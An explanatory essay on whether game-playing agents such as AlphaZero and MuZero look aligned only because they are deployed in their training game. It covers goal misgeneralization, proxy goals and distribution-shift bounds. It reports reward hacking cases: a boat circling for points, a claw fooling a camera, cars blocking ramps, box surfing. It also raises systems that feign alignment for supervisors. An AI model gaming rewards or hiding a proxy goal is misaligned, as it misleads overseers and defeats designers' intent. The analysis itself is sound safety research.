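# Do Game-Playing AI Agents Look Aligned Only Because They Are Deployed in the Game They Trained On?

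## How game agents are trained and why they appear aligned

AlphaZero is a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. The AI company DeepMind presented it in 2017, a year after its earlier program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero started from random moves, with the rules of each game but no examples of human play. After 34 hours of training at Go, it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero, its immediate predecessor. In chess, it played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion program, and lost none.

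DeepMind trained AlphaZero to win at Go, and it does. AI researchers call a system aligned when it pursues what its designers want, so AlphaZero appears aligned. But a program with a different goal could have the same record if both goals called for the same moves in every game it played. AlphaZero only plays the game it trained on. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the three games, so the one that plays Go has never been given a chess position. How much the record shows about the goal therefore depends on how the training works and what it leaves undetermined.

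### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program that learns is the agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. In Plaat's (2026) textbook on game programs, *Learning to Play*, the state of a board game is the position on the board, and an action is a move. The reward is usually +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the end. An episode is one complete run, such as a game of Go.

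A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and it assigns a probability to each action available in a given state. Training adjusts those probabilities so that the agent collects more reward per episode. The policy has to pick moves that lead to wins, but training doesn't require it to contain a representation of winning.

Since the reward in Go arrives only once, after a couple of hundred moves, the agent needs a way to judge the positions in between. It uses a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from a given state. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a position from which a player wins 70% of the time and loses 30% of the time has a value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Values obey the Bellman equation, V(s) = R + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′). The value of a state s equals the reward R from the next action, plus the values of the states s′ that may follow, each weighted by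 its probability P(s′) and by a discount γ that makes later rewards count for less. In Go there is no discount (γ = 1) and R is zero until the end, so the value of a position is the expected value of the next position, and the final result affects the values of positions all the way back to the opening.

For a small game such as noughts and crosses, a program can store these values in a table. Go has roughly 10^170 legal positions, and AlphaZero trained on only a tiny fraction of them, about 2.9 billion (700,000 updates on batches of 4,096 positions). The agent therefore uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), which gives an answer even for positions it has never seen. Almost any game of Go soon reaches a position that no training game contained, so AlphaZero constantly generalizes, even in the game it trained on.

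### One cycle of AlphaZero's training

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end. Its parameters are random at the start of training, so both outputs are useless at first.

The program then plays a game against itself. Before each move, it uses Monte Carlo tree search to run 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows one line of possible moves, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree explored so far, the program adds the network's value for that position to the running average of every move leading there. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program instead scores the result exactly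 by the rules of Go. After 800 simulations, it picks a move at random, in proportion to how often the search tried each one. A little noise in the starting probabilities gives unpromising moves a chance too.

The same network and search choose the moves for both sides until the game ends. The rules then determine the outcome z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

The last step changes the network. For each sampled position, the program compares what the network produced with what the search and the game delivered, and adjusts the parameters to make this quantity smaller:

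(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the outcome z and the network's estimate v. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and the update lowers the estimate. The sum compares the network's probability p(a) for each move a with π(a), the share of the search spent on that move. The sum is smallest when the two match, so if the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the move took up 60% of the search, the update makes that move more probable. The remaining term only keeps the parameters θ from growing large.

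The newest network then plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. Because the search looks further ahead than the network alone, it plays slightly better. The network improves by imitating it, which in turn makes the search stronger. Plaat adds that self-play puts the lessons in a sensible order because the opponent is always exactly as good as the learner. Silver and colleagues ran this loop through 21 million games of Go.

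Plaat separates the training phase from a later usage phase, in which the search works as before but the program uses the finished network without training it further. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move that its search tried most often. The board, legal moves and rule for winning are the same as in training.

The designers' goal enters this process only through the score z at the end of each game and the scoring of finished games inside the search. Everything else is a learned estimate. In the middle of a game of Go, 800 simulations will rarely come near the end, so the move presumably depends almost entirely on what the network has learned to rate highly.

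### What a good record leaves open

The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to bring about, in this case winning at Go. A proxy goal is a different goal that leads to the same behaviour in the situations met in training. Under the usual rules of Go, a player wins by finishing with the higher score, which comes mostly from surrounding more of the board. An agent that plays from its network alone, without a search that knows the rules, may have learned to win, or it may have learned to surround as much as it needs to outscore the opponent. Ordinary games could not show which goal it learned, but a game under reversed rules, in which the lower score wins, could do so immediately.

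This test is unfair because nothing in training indicated that the rule for winning could change. That also explains why the record doesn't show which goal the agent learned. If training contains nothing that separates two goals, it gives the agent no reason to learn one over the other.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point out that two settings of a network's parameters can perform equally well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Training may produce either one, depending on chance, such as the random starting values, and on inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training method to arrive at some solutions more readily than others. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect that a proxy will often be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it depends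 on simpler features or because it provides more frequent feedback than a reward that comes once per game.

An agent's training distribution is the set of situations it meets in training, together with how often each occurs. For AlphaZero, these are the positions that arise when successive versions of one network play themselves. Distribution shift is any difference between those situations and the ones met in deployment. Even a match against an unfamiliar opponent involves some shift, because the opponent plays moves that self-play seldom produces. Opponents have beaten superhuman Go programs by steering games into positions that are rare in self-play. This shift is still modest compared with a new rule or a new board.

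An agent is apparently aligned if its behaviour matches the intended goal wherever anyone has observed it, whatever goal produces that behaviour. Apparent alignment can involve deceit, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) raises the concern that future systems may appear aligned because they know what their supervisors are looking for. AlphaZero has no information about supervisors. An agent of its kind can appear aligned simply because it pursues a proxy for the intended goal and has not been in a situation where the two would lead to different behaviour.

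Shah and colleagues define goals through behaviour, which avoids the question of whether a network that maps positions to moves has a goal at all. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view the agent as performing that task well there, and the definition requires no inner representation or "desire". Langosco and colleagues likewise ask whether the pursuit of some reward explains an agent's path through the environment better than a fixed, unoptimized rule would. Under these definitions, several goals may describe AlphaZero equally well as long as it stays in its own game, and the question of which one it learned can be answered only in terms of what it would do elsewhere.

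Looking inside the network gives only limited evidence about an agent's goal. Ngo and colleagues cite research showing that AlphaZero learned human chess concepts such as king safety. This is good evidence that the network represents features of the game that matter for winning. But it doesn't show whether the agent aims to win or only to keep its king safe, because an agent with either aim would track king safety.

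### Three kinds of failure

When a trained agent does something its designers did not want, the cause may be the goal it learned, its competence or the reward. A hypothetical apple-picking robot could fail in any of these ways. Its designers want ripe apples in the basket, and they train it in an orchard with a reward of +1 for each ripe apple it puts in the basket.

Suppose a robot is rewarded for picking ripe apples in an orchard where every ripe apple is red and every unripe one is green. It is then moved to an orchard where one variety stays green when ripe and another turns red weeks before it ripens. The robot still picks skillfully, but it fills the basket with red, unripe apples. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the training reward was correct.

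Now suppose the robot has to work at dusk, which it never did in training. It closes its gripper on empty air and drives into a tree. This is a capability failure, because the robot pursues no goal well, not even red apples.

To illustrate reward misspecification, suppose the designers had measured success with a sensor that counts apples as they drop into the basket. The robot repeatedly takes an apple out and drops it back in. The reward itself is at fault because it gives points for behaviour nobody wanted, and the problem can appear during training, without any change of orchard. Exploiting such a fault is called reward hacking, or specification gaming. Ngo and colleagues describe a real case in which people watched a claw through a camera and rewarded it for grabbing a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that the claw appeared to be grasping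 the ball.

The distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure is less sharp than the apple example implies. Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization only if the agent is also capable of the intended task in the new setting, and they count it as capable if a little further tuning would make it perform the task well. A robot that could not grip green apples would instead be a case of capability failure. Langosco and colleagues do not include this condition, but they stress that an incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a competent one can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. The remedies also differ. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model should make capability failures rarer, but if the agent has learned the wrong idea of what is desirable, a better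 model helps it achieve the wrong goal.

The rules of Go define winning, so a reward of +1 for a win is about as exact as a reward can be. (Chess and shogi required a small compromise, as Silver and colleagues cut off very long training games and scored them as draws.) Reward misspecification is therefore not much of a worry for AlphaZero, but it is still uncertain which goal the agent learned from a correct reward.

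### Two explanations of the record

The question has become practical because researchers are now trying to build agents of this kind that work outside games. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, write that agents like AlphaZero "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended reality. They expect agents that keep learning from experience to cross that gap, and to be correctable along the way. Both have since started companies with that aim. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes Silver's company as committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton's Oak Lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time.

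Whether AlphaZero's success is a reason for confidence in such agents depends on what explains it. One possibility is that training on an exact reward over millions of games produces agents whose goal is what the reward describes. These agents should keep pursuing that goal when the game changes, unless the change is so great that they can no longer play well. Another possibility is that the agents only appear to have the intended goal because the game stays the same. They could be pursuing a proxy, and a change that separates the proxy from the intended goal should sometimes reveal a skilled agent pursuing the wrong one. More wins at ordinary Go are equally likely under both explanations, so the evidence has to come from cases in which the game or the opponent is different.

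## What "the same game" means and when it hides a proxy goal

A match between AlphaZero and a human professional follows the rules of the training games but soon leaves the positions that were common in self-play. Training-deployment identity means that designers use an agent in the same game it trained on. Whether the match meets this condition depends on what "same" means, and the word has at least four possible meanings. A proxy goal that stays hidden when the game is the same in a strict sense can become visible when it is the same only in a loose sense.

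### Four senses of "the same game"

In the loosest sense, only the rules and the reward are the same, as they are in all of AlphaZero's matches.

A slightly stricter definition also requires the same starting positions. Go normally begins with an empty board, in both training and matches. If a teacher asks the program to play on from the middle of a famous game, the rules are the same but the starting position is different. Starting positions affect what a program learns. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, note that AlphaZero begins every training game from the opening position. In the version they describe, it also picks moves at random only during the first part of a game, so it explores later positions less. They built a variant, Go-Exploit, that begins many of its training games from an archive of positions it has already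 encountered. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit learned more from the same amount of training and beat standard AlphaZero in head-to-head play.

An even stricter definition requires play to reach the same situations about as often as it did in training. Keeping the same rules and starting position doesn't guarantee this, because the opponent chooses half of the moves. Suppose an agent learns noughts and crosses by always opening in the centre against a partner that always answers in a corner. If a new opponent answers on an edge, the agent faces a position it never met in training after only two moves, even though the rules, the reward and the empty board are the same.

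Self-play is more varied than this partner, but it leaves gaps even in a game this small. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses and compared its value estimates with the true value of every legal position. The program played optimally, but its estimates were wrong for many positions, and the errors were largest for positions it had rarely or never seen in training. In some cases the network confidently predicted a loss in a position that was a win.

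An agent can also create new situations through its own actions. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples in a grid where monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy the monsters on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. When episodes lasted 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Only the episode length had changed, but by destroying the monsters the agent had put itself in a situation it rarely encountered in training.

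In the strictest sense, two games are the same only if they also have the same consequences outside the game. AlphaZero's training games had no such consequences. If a teacher lets beginners practise against the program, every board position might be familiar, but each game now affects whether a beginner enjoys Go and keeps playing. The designers may well care about that, but the training games contained no information about it.

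### The argument and its premises

Call everything that happens from the start of an episode to its end a course of play. The claim that game agents look aligned because their game stays the same then rests on these premises:

1. The reward states the intended goal.
2. If two goals agree on every course of play that the agent reaches, they produce the same results there.
3. Deployment reaches only courses of play that training covered.

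Therefore, if several goals agree on what training covered, good results in deployment cannot show which of them the agent learned. A further premise extends the argument beyond games:

4. An open world brings courses of play that training did not cover, so premise 3 fails there.

The first premise, that the reward is correct, holds almost by definition in Go. In most other tasks, the reward is a measurement that can go wrong, like the apple-picking robot's sensor. The conclusion would follow even with a faulty reward, because two goals that agree on everything the agent does produce the same record whatever the reward was. The premise rules out a faulty reward as the cause of a wrong goal, so if the agent still has the wrong goal, the fault must have arisen in learning. Some people think a correct reward explains the good record by itself, but that is a separate dispute.

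The second premise depends on what it means for goals to agree. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which behaviour is best for an agent, so Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat such rewards as the same goal. A proxy goal has to differ from the intended goal by more than this, but the two don't have to be equivalent in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, divide a task into levels, such as different mazes, and call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A policy that is best for the intended goal may not be best for the proxy. Suppose a customer wants a parcel delivered, but the courier's proxy goal is to deliver it and ring the bell twice,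 and the ringing makes no difference to the customer. A courier that follows the proxy satisfies the customer. A courier that delivers without ringing also satisfies the customer but fails to achieve the proxy goal.

The third premise requires deployment to present the same situations as training, not just the same rules. It is the easiest premise to attack with evidence from games, specifically the defeats of superhuman Go programs. How often each situation occurs in deployment doesn't matter if the proxy and intended goals agree on everything training covered, but it matters a great deal if they agree only nearly always, because deployment may make the exceptions common.

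The premise about open worlds requires more than new situations, because a new situation can cause harm only if the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour in it. New wallpaper in a corridor is a new situation for a delivery robot, but both goals will probably still call for the same route. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) includes this condition in its definition of goal misgeneralization, under which the agent's behaviour fits both goals in the training environments but only the wrong one in the test environments.

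None of this makes a proxy goal likely. A record that fits both goals equally well doesn't change their relative odds, so someone who had a good reason to expect the intended goal can still expect it.

### A robot that delivers to a blue tile

Suppose a company trains two robots to carry parcels across a tiled floor. Each robot gets a reward of 1 when a parcel reaches the customer and 0 otherwise. In training, the customer always stands on the only blue tile. One robot learns to bring parcels to the customer, and the other learns to bring them to the blue tile.

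Each robot makes 1,000 deliveries over 1,000 identical levels. The company then moves the customer to a different tile in 10% of the levels. The customer-seeking robot still makes 1,000 deliveries if it can find people elsewhere on the floor. The tile-seeking robot makes 900. In the other 100 levels, it crosses the floor just as skilfully but leaves the parcel on an empty blue tile.

As long as the customer stays put, the wrong goal does no harm, but training doesn't correct it either. Reinforcement learning changes an agent through differences in reward, and the tile-seeking robot already earns the maximum in every level, so nothing pushes it towards the customer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the same point about non-distinguishing levels in general, which "never offer a training signal" against pursuing the proxy. Training can correct the goal only through levels in which the robot fails.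 If the company moves the customer in 10% of the training levels, the tile-seeking robot averages a reward of 0.9 and the customer-seeking robot averages 1.0, so training can favour the customer-seeking one.

A few training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy may not be enough to rule out the proxy. Training never finds the best policy, and designers stop when the result is good enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that always pursues the proxy can pass if the share of levels that separate the goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. Suppose the customer is off the blue tile in one training level out of 1,000, and the company accepts any robot within 0.01 of the best possible average. The tile-seeking robot scores 0.999 and passes. If customers in the real building are off the tile 90% of the time, it makes only 100 deliveries out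 of 1,000. If the customer had been off the tile in 10% of the training levels, the robot's shortfall would have been 0.1, and the company would have rejected it. The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces such a policy.

### How large the gap can become

The robot's two goals either agree completely or disagree completely. In general, a proxy may agree only approximately with the intended goal, and one can then calculate how much worse the agent might do on the intended goal if the game changes.

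Let U(τ) be the score from 0 to 1 that the intended goal gives to a course of play τ, and let G(τ) be the score that the proxy gives it. P(τ) is the probability of τ in training and Q(τ) its probability in deployment. The average gap between the goals in training is

e = Σ P(τ) |U(τ) − G(τ)|

The bars make every gap count as positive. Without them, a course of play the proxy overrates could cancel out one it underrates.

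Suppose that deployment makes no covered course of play more than C times as likely as it was in training, and that uncovered courses have a total probability of p. For covered courses, Q(τ) is at most C × P(τ), so together they add at most C × e to the average gap. For uncovered courses, training gives no information, and the gap could be as large as the scale allows, which is 1. They add at most p. The result is

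average gap in deployment ≤ Ce + p

If e = 0.001, C = 1 and p = 0, the gap in deployment is at most 0.001, as small as in training. When C = 1 and p = 0, deployment has exactly the same distribution as training, because probabilities that never exceed the training ones and still add up to 1 must equal them. This is training-deployment identity in the sense of the same situations.

If C = 50 and p = 0.1, the limit becomes 50 × 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.15. An agent that averages 0.95 by the proxy is then guaranteed an average of only 0.80 by the intended goal. A gap this large can occur. Suppose the goals disagree completely on 1 in 1,000 training games, and games of this kind make up 50 in 1,000 deployment games. Another 100 in 1,000 deployment games are of a kind absent from training, and the goals disagree completely on those too. The goals then disagree on 150 in 1,000 deployment games, or 0.15.

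For the delivery robot, e = 0 and p = 0.1, so the limit is 0.1 whatever C is, and the robot does miss 100 deliveries in 1,000. But the company couldn't have been sure that e was zero. If 1,000 randomly drawn training levels contain no disagreement, the true rate might still be as high as 0.003, at 95% confidence. With C = 50, that alone would allow a gap of 0.15.

Ratios like C are standard in the theory of learning from recorded data, where an algorithm receives a fixed set of past experience and can't collect more. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the ratio as

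C* = max d*(s,a) / d^b(s,a)

where d* is how often the best policy meets a state s and takes an action a there, and d^b is how often the same pair appears in the data. A value near 1 means that the data closely resemble what an expert would do. If the best policy depends on something absent from the data, C* is infinite. In that case, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the policy that produced the data. These results concern how well an agent can learn a given reward and not which goal it ends up with, but the difficulty is similar: experience of one set of situations gives no guarantee about others.

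The largest ratio is a strict measure. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) notes that even two bell curves of equal width have no largest ratio if one is shifted, because the ratio keeps growing towards the tail. It therefore replaces the ratio with a separate term for the shift, which has to be bounded or estimated independently. The calculation above can avoid the problem by also counting a course of play as uncovered, and so including it in p, whenever it has become more than C times as likely. Suppose the customer's position along a corridor follows a bell curve that shifts by one standard deviation, and e = 0.001. The limit is then about 0.14 for C = 5, 0.026 for C = 20 and 0.050 for C = 50. It is higher at C = 5 than at C = 20 because more play counts as uncovered, and higher at C = 50 because the known error is multiplied by a larger number.

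Probably no one could calculate useful numbers for a real Go program. AlphaZero's training included a little randomness at every move, so hardly any legal game had a probability of exactly zero, but a particular human's style may be many orders of magnitude more likely in a match than it was in self-play. To get a sensible C, one would have to group positions that the network treats alike, and it isn't clear how to choose the groups.

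The limit is also a worst case, because it assumes the full gap of 1 for everything new. But AlphaZero plays well in many positions it has never seen. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) argues that analyses of this type are often too pessimistic when the new data are related to the old in some deeper way, even if the two don't overlap. That seems to me a fair criticism of the number, but less so of the argument.

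Any claim better than the worst case requires an assumption about how the agent generalizes. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), which deals with classifiers, suggests checking whether all the reasonably simple functions that fit the training data have low error on the new data. The blue tile example fails this kind of test because "go to the tile" and "go to the customer" are both simple but lead to different places.

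### When the agent pursues the proxy

The calculation holds for a fixed policy, whose courses of play have set probabilities in a given deployment environment. An agent that optimizes G during deployment instead chooses courses of play by their proxy score, so it favours any with high G, including those with low U. C and p then depend on the agent's choices, and a gap that was rare under ordinary behaviour can become the usual result.

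*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) demonstrated this in a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true goal was to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy was average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed usually means less commuting time. But cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true score was about 25 times worse than with ordinary driving. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the ordinary data included almost no cases in which the proxy failed. This is reward hacking, because the designers wrote the proxy into the reward, but an agent that had learned the proxy would have the same incentive.

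Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the original behaviour. With both improvements measured in standard deviations,

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved: it is the average, over the new behaviour, of how many times as likely each state-action pair has become, minus 1. If r = 0.9, the proxy score rises by 2 and χ² = 4, the true score must rise by at least 1.25. If χ² is instead 100, the true score could fall by as much as 2.6. The theorem applies only if the new behaviour stays within states and actions that the original behaviour sometimes produced, so it has no equivalent of p.

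Designers can use this to hold an agent back. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalized the cars for departing from the situations of ordinary driving, the commuting cost, which was the true score, fell to about half its original level. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* instead stops the optimization early, before a higher proxy score starts to lower the true one. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method for recorded data that lowers its value estimates wherever the data are thin, so that the agent relies on what the data cover well. Each of these methods gives up some possible reward to keep the agent closer to what is familiar.

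The way AlphaZero trains gives it some protection against misjudging positions. Self-play uses the same kind of search as a match, so if the network overrates some type of position, the program tends to steer towards it in training. If it then loses, the next update lowers the estimate. This works only for mistakes that its own play exposes, and only for options that exist in the training game.

### Positions that a planner never reaches

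A program that plans ahead complicates the argument. AlphaZero's search assigns values to many positions that never appear on the board, and Trudeau and Bowling stress that good play depends on those values being accurate. Two goals might give the same value to every position reached in play but different values to positions the search considered and rejected, so they might not lead to the same moves.

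Consider a planner with three available outcomes:

| Outcome | Intended goal (U) | Proxy goal (G) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Both goals rank A first, so a planner with either goal always goes to A, and its record is perfect. The goals assign very different values to B and D, but nobody sees this while A is available. If a change in the game removes A, a planner with the intended goal goes to B, and one with the proxy goal goes to D, which is worth only 0.1 to the designers.

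Now suppose that B is worth 0.95 under the intended goal and still 0.2 under the proxy. The proxy planner still chooses A, which is worth 0.9 under both goals, so the two goals match on every position it reaches. But a planner with the intended goal would have chosen B. Matching on reached positions therefore guarantees only that the record gets the same score under both goals, which is the whole of premise 2. To produce the same behaviour, both goals must also rank the chosen option above the rejected ones at every decision the agent faces, though the size of the margin doesn't matter.

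A record of an agent's moves is somewhat better evidence of its goals than its final scores are. Every move that an optimal agent makes rules out the goals under which another available move would have been better. Amin and Singh write these conditions as a set of inequalities, and any reward that satisfies all of them remains possible. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid with walls always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. Its behaviour in this grid fits both possibilities. After the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's behaviour shows that it also values y, and that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

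Those inferences assume that the experimenter can see what the agent would do from every square, but a match record shows only the paths it took. Even the fuller information leaves much about the agent's rewards uncertain when it comes from a single environment. Amin and Singh tried to recover the rewards of a 10×10 grid, where the best square was worth 10, from behaviour in one maze at a time. They tested 100 mazes and a range of settings for the method, and even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged some square by more than 5.

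A planner can also have wrong values that don't affect its play. Grupen and colleagues found positions in noughts and crosses where AlphaZero's network chose the winning move while predicting a loss, and they conclude that search hides such defects. The policy and value function can even learn different proxies, as they did in the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on the video game CoinRun.

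Observing an agent in more varied environments can resolve much of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh show that if an experimenter can freely choose where each action leads, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For a grid of 100 squares, their procedure would take about 21 environments to find every reward to within 1% of the range. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that if an agent acts with a controlled amount of randomness, its behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can reveal the reward up to a constant. Both results assume that the agent pursues its own goal optimally in each new environment, but a trained network may fail there through lack of skill.

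## Other explanations for the good record of game agents

According to the sameness argument, game agents have a good record because they never encounter situations that would reveal a proxy goal. But Go differs from most real tasks in other ways. A win is exactly what the designers want, the program plans with the true rules, its moves change only the board, it has no information about anything else, and nobody minds how it wins. Any of these features might explain the record, whether or not the agent has a hidden proxy goal. The most useful evidence comes from cases that change one feature and leave the others mostly unchanged.

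### A reward that matches the goal

Chess is one of the few tasks whose goal designers can write down completely. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that a chess player typically wants to win and cares about everything else, such as keeping the queen, only as a means to that. The usual reward for wins and losses therefore captures the whole goal. An agent that raises its average reward must be getting better results, so more training on this reward can't pull its play away from what the designers want. Most other tasks have too many possible states, and too many things that matter in them, for anyone to write down the goal completely.

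In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course, and most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the others. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. It found a lagoon where it could drive in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

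The boat misbehaved in the same game it trained on, so sameness alone is not enough for a good record. The sameness argument allows for this because one of its premises is that the reward matches the intended goal. Sameness did make training a fair preview of the boat's behavior, because the boat circled there too, where its developers could see it. Such previews probably make the record of game agents look better, since developers can fix or drop an agent that misbehaves in training before they present it to anyone.

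DeepMind (2020) interprets the targets as a shaping reward, extra reward along the way that makes a goal easier to learn. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if it is potential-based, meaning that designers give every state s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and reward the agent with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. With no discount (γ = 1), a boat that goes ten metres forward and ten metres back gains 10 and then loses 10, so driving in a circle adds no net reward. The targets in the lagoon gave reward on every lap, which made circling the best policy.

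A much smaller error can have the same effect. Van Roy analyses what happens when designers give some reward to a step that is useful only because it leads to the goal. Suppose an agent has to wait 100 time steps, on average, for a chance to reach a stepping stone. It earns −1 for each time step there, and can then move to the goal, earn 20 and start again. Each round takes 102 time steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the designers instead reward the stepping stone with +1, a full round earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes this reward never leaves, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible result. Van Roy states a theorem that even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to this outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

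Van Roy describes a similar result in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers fitted a reward to people's choices between short stretches of play. Their agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stalled at the top.

AlphaZero's designers rewarded it only for the result of the game, so it couldn't earn reward by pursuing a step towards winning, such as keeping its queen safe, instead of the win itself. Good behaviour doesn't strictly require an exact reward, since OpenAI notes that imperfect proxies often work well. An exact reward does rule out failures like that of the boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race, though the agent could still learn a hidden proxy goal.

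### The right result by the wrong means

Even a correct score can produce behaviour that designers don't want. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. After a preparation phase, the hiders received +1 at each time step if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite.

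After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort. In this simulator, an agent can move itself whether or not it is touching the ground, and if it holds the box beneath it, the box moves too.

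Baker and colleagues count this "box surfing" as one of six stages of growing skill, but they also list it among the exploits they would like future environments to prevent. The list also includes hiders running away from the play area behind a shield of boxes. OpenAI adds in its post about the project that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics.

The surfing seekers really did find the hiders, so the reward was not at fault. The fault was in the simulated physics, which was supposed to resemble the real world and in places did not. Go has no equivalent problem, because the rules in a Go program don't approximate a more real version of Go. Any move they allow is legitimate, however odd it looks. A good record therefore requires a score that rewards the right result and an environment that excludes unacceptable ways of reaching it. A board game meets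 both conditions almost automatically.

### The true rules inside the search

AlphaZero's search scores finished games by the rules in both training and matches, so part of the goal is written into the program that plays. Silver and colleagues also designed the search to use the rules to determine the position after each simulated move and to exclude illegal moves.

MuZero, a later DeepMind program, replaces the rules inside its search with a model that it learns from experience (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). It converts the current board into a large set of numbers called a hidden state. For each imagined move, it computes the next hidden state and predicts the reward, the value and the probabilities of the moves that follow. The hidden state doesn't have to match any real board, as long as these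 predictions are accurate.

When a simulation reaches the end of a game, AlphaZero stops it and takes the exact result from the rules. MuZero uses the network's estimate even for finished positions, and its search can continue past the end of the game. In training, MuZero treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result. MuZero also excludes illegal moves only at the current position in the real game, and deeper in the search it relies on what the network has learned.

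*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) translated MuZero's hidden states back into pictures of the board. In one search from Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the program's search included stones placed on occupied points and moves after the end of the game. But its value estimates stayed accurate for up to ten steps past the end, which helps to explain why these impossible moves did so little harm.

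Taking the rules out of the search hardly affected the record. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, MuZero played as well as AlphaZero even when both had ten seconds per move, although MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. Both programs had the same games and reward, so this is strong evidence that the good record doesn't depend on having the true rules inside the search.

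The difference could matter if the game changed. MuZero's designers defined a win during training, through a reward of +1, 0 or −1 at the end of each real game. During a match, however, its search has no definition of a win and plans only with learned estimates of value. AlphaZero's search also relies mostly on learned estimates, but it scores finished games by the rules it is given. Suppose someone reversed the scoring rule of Go and updated AlphaZero's copy of the rules. AlphaZero would probably play the last few moves well, because its search would immediately score finished games correctly. In the opening, where simulations rarely reach the end of the game, it would still favour positions that won under the old rule. MuZero would pursue the old kind of win until the last move, unless further training changed its estimates.

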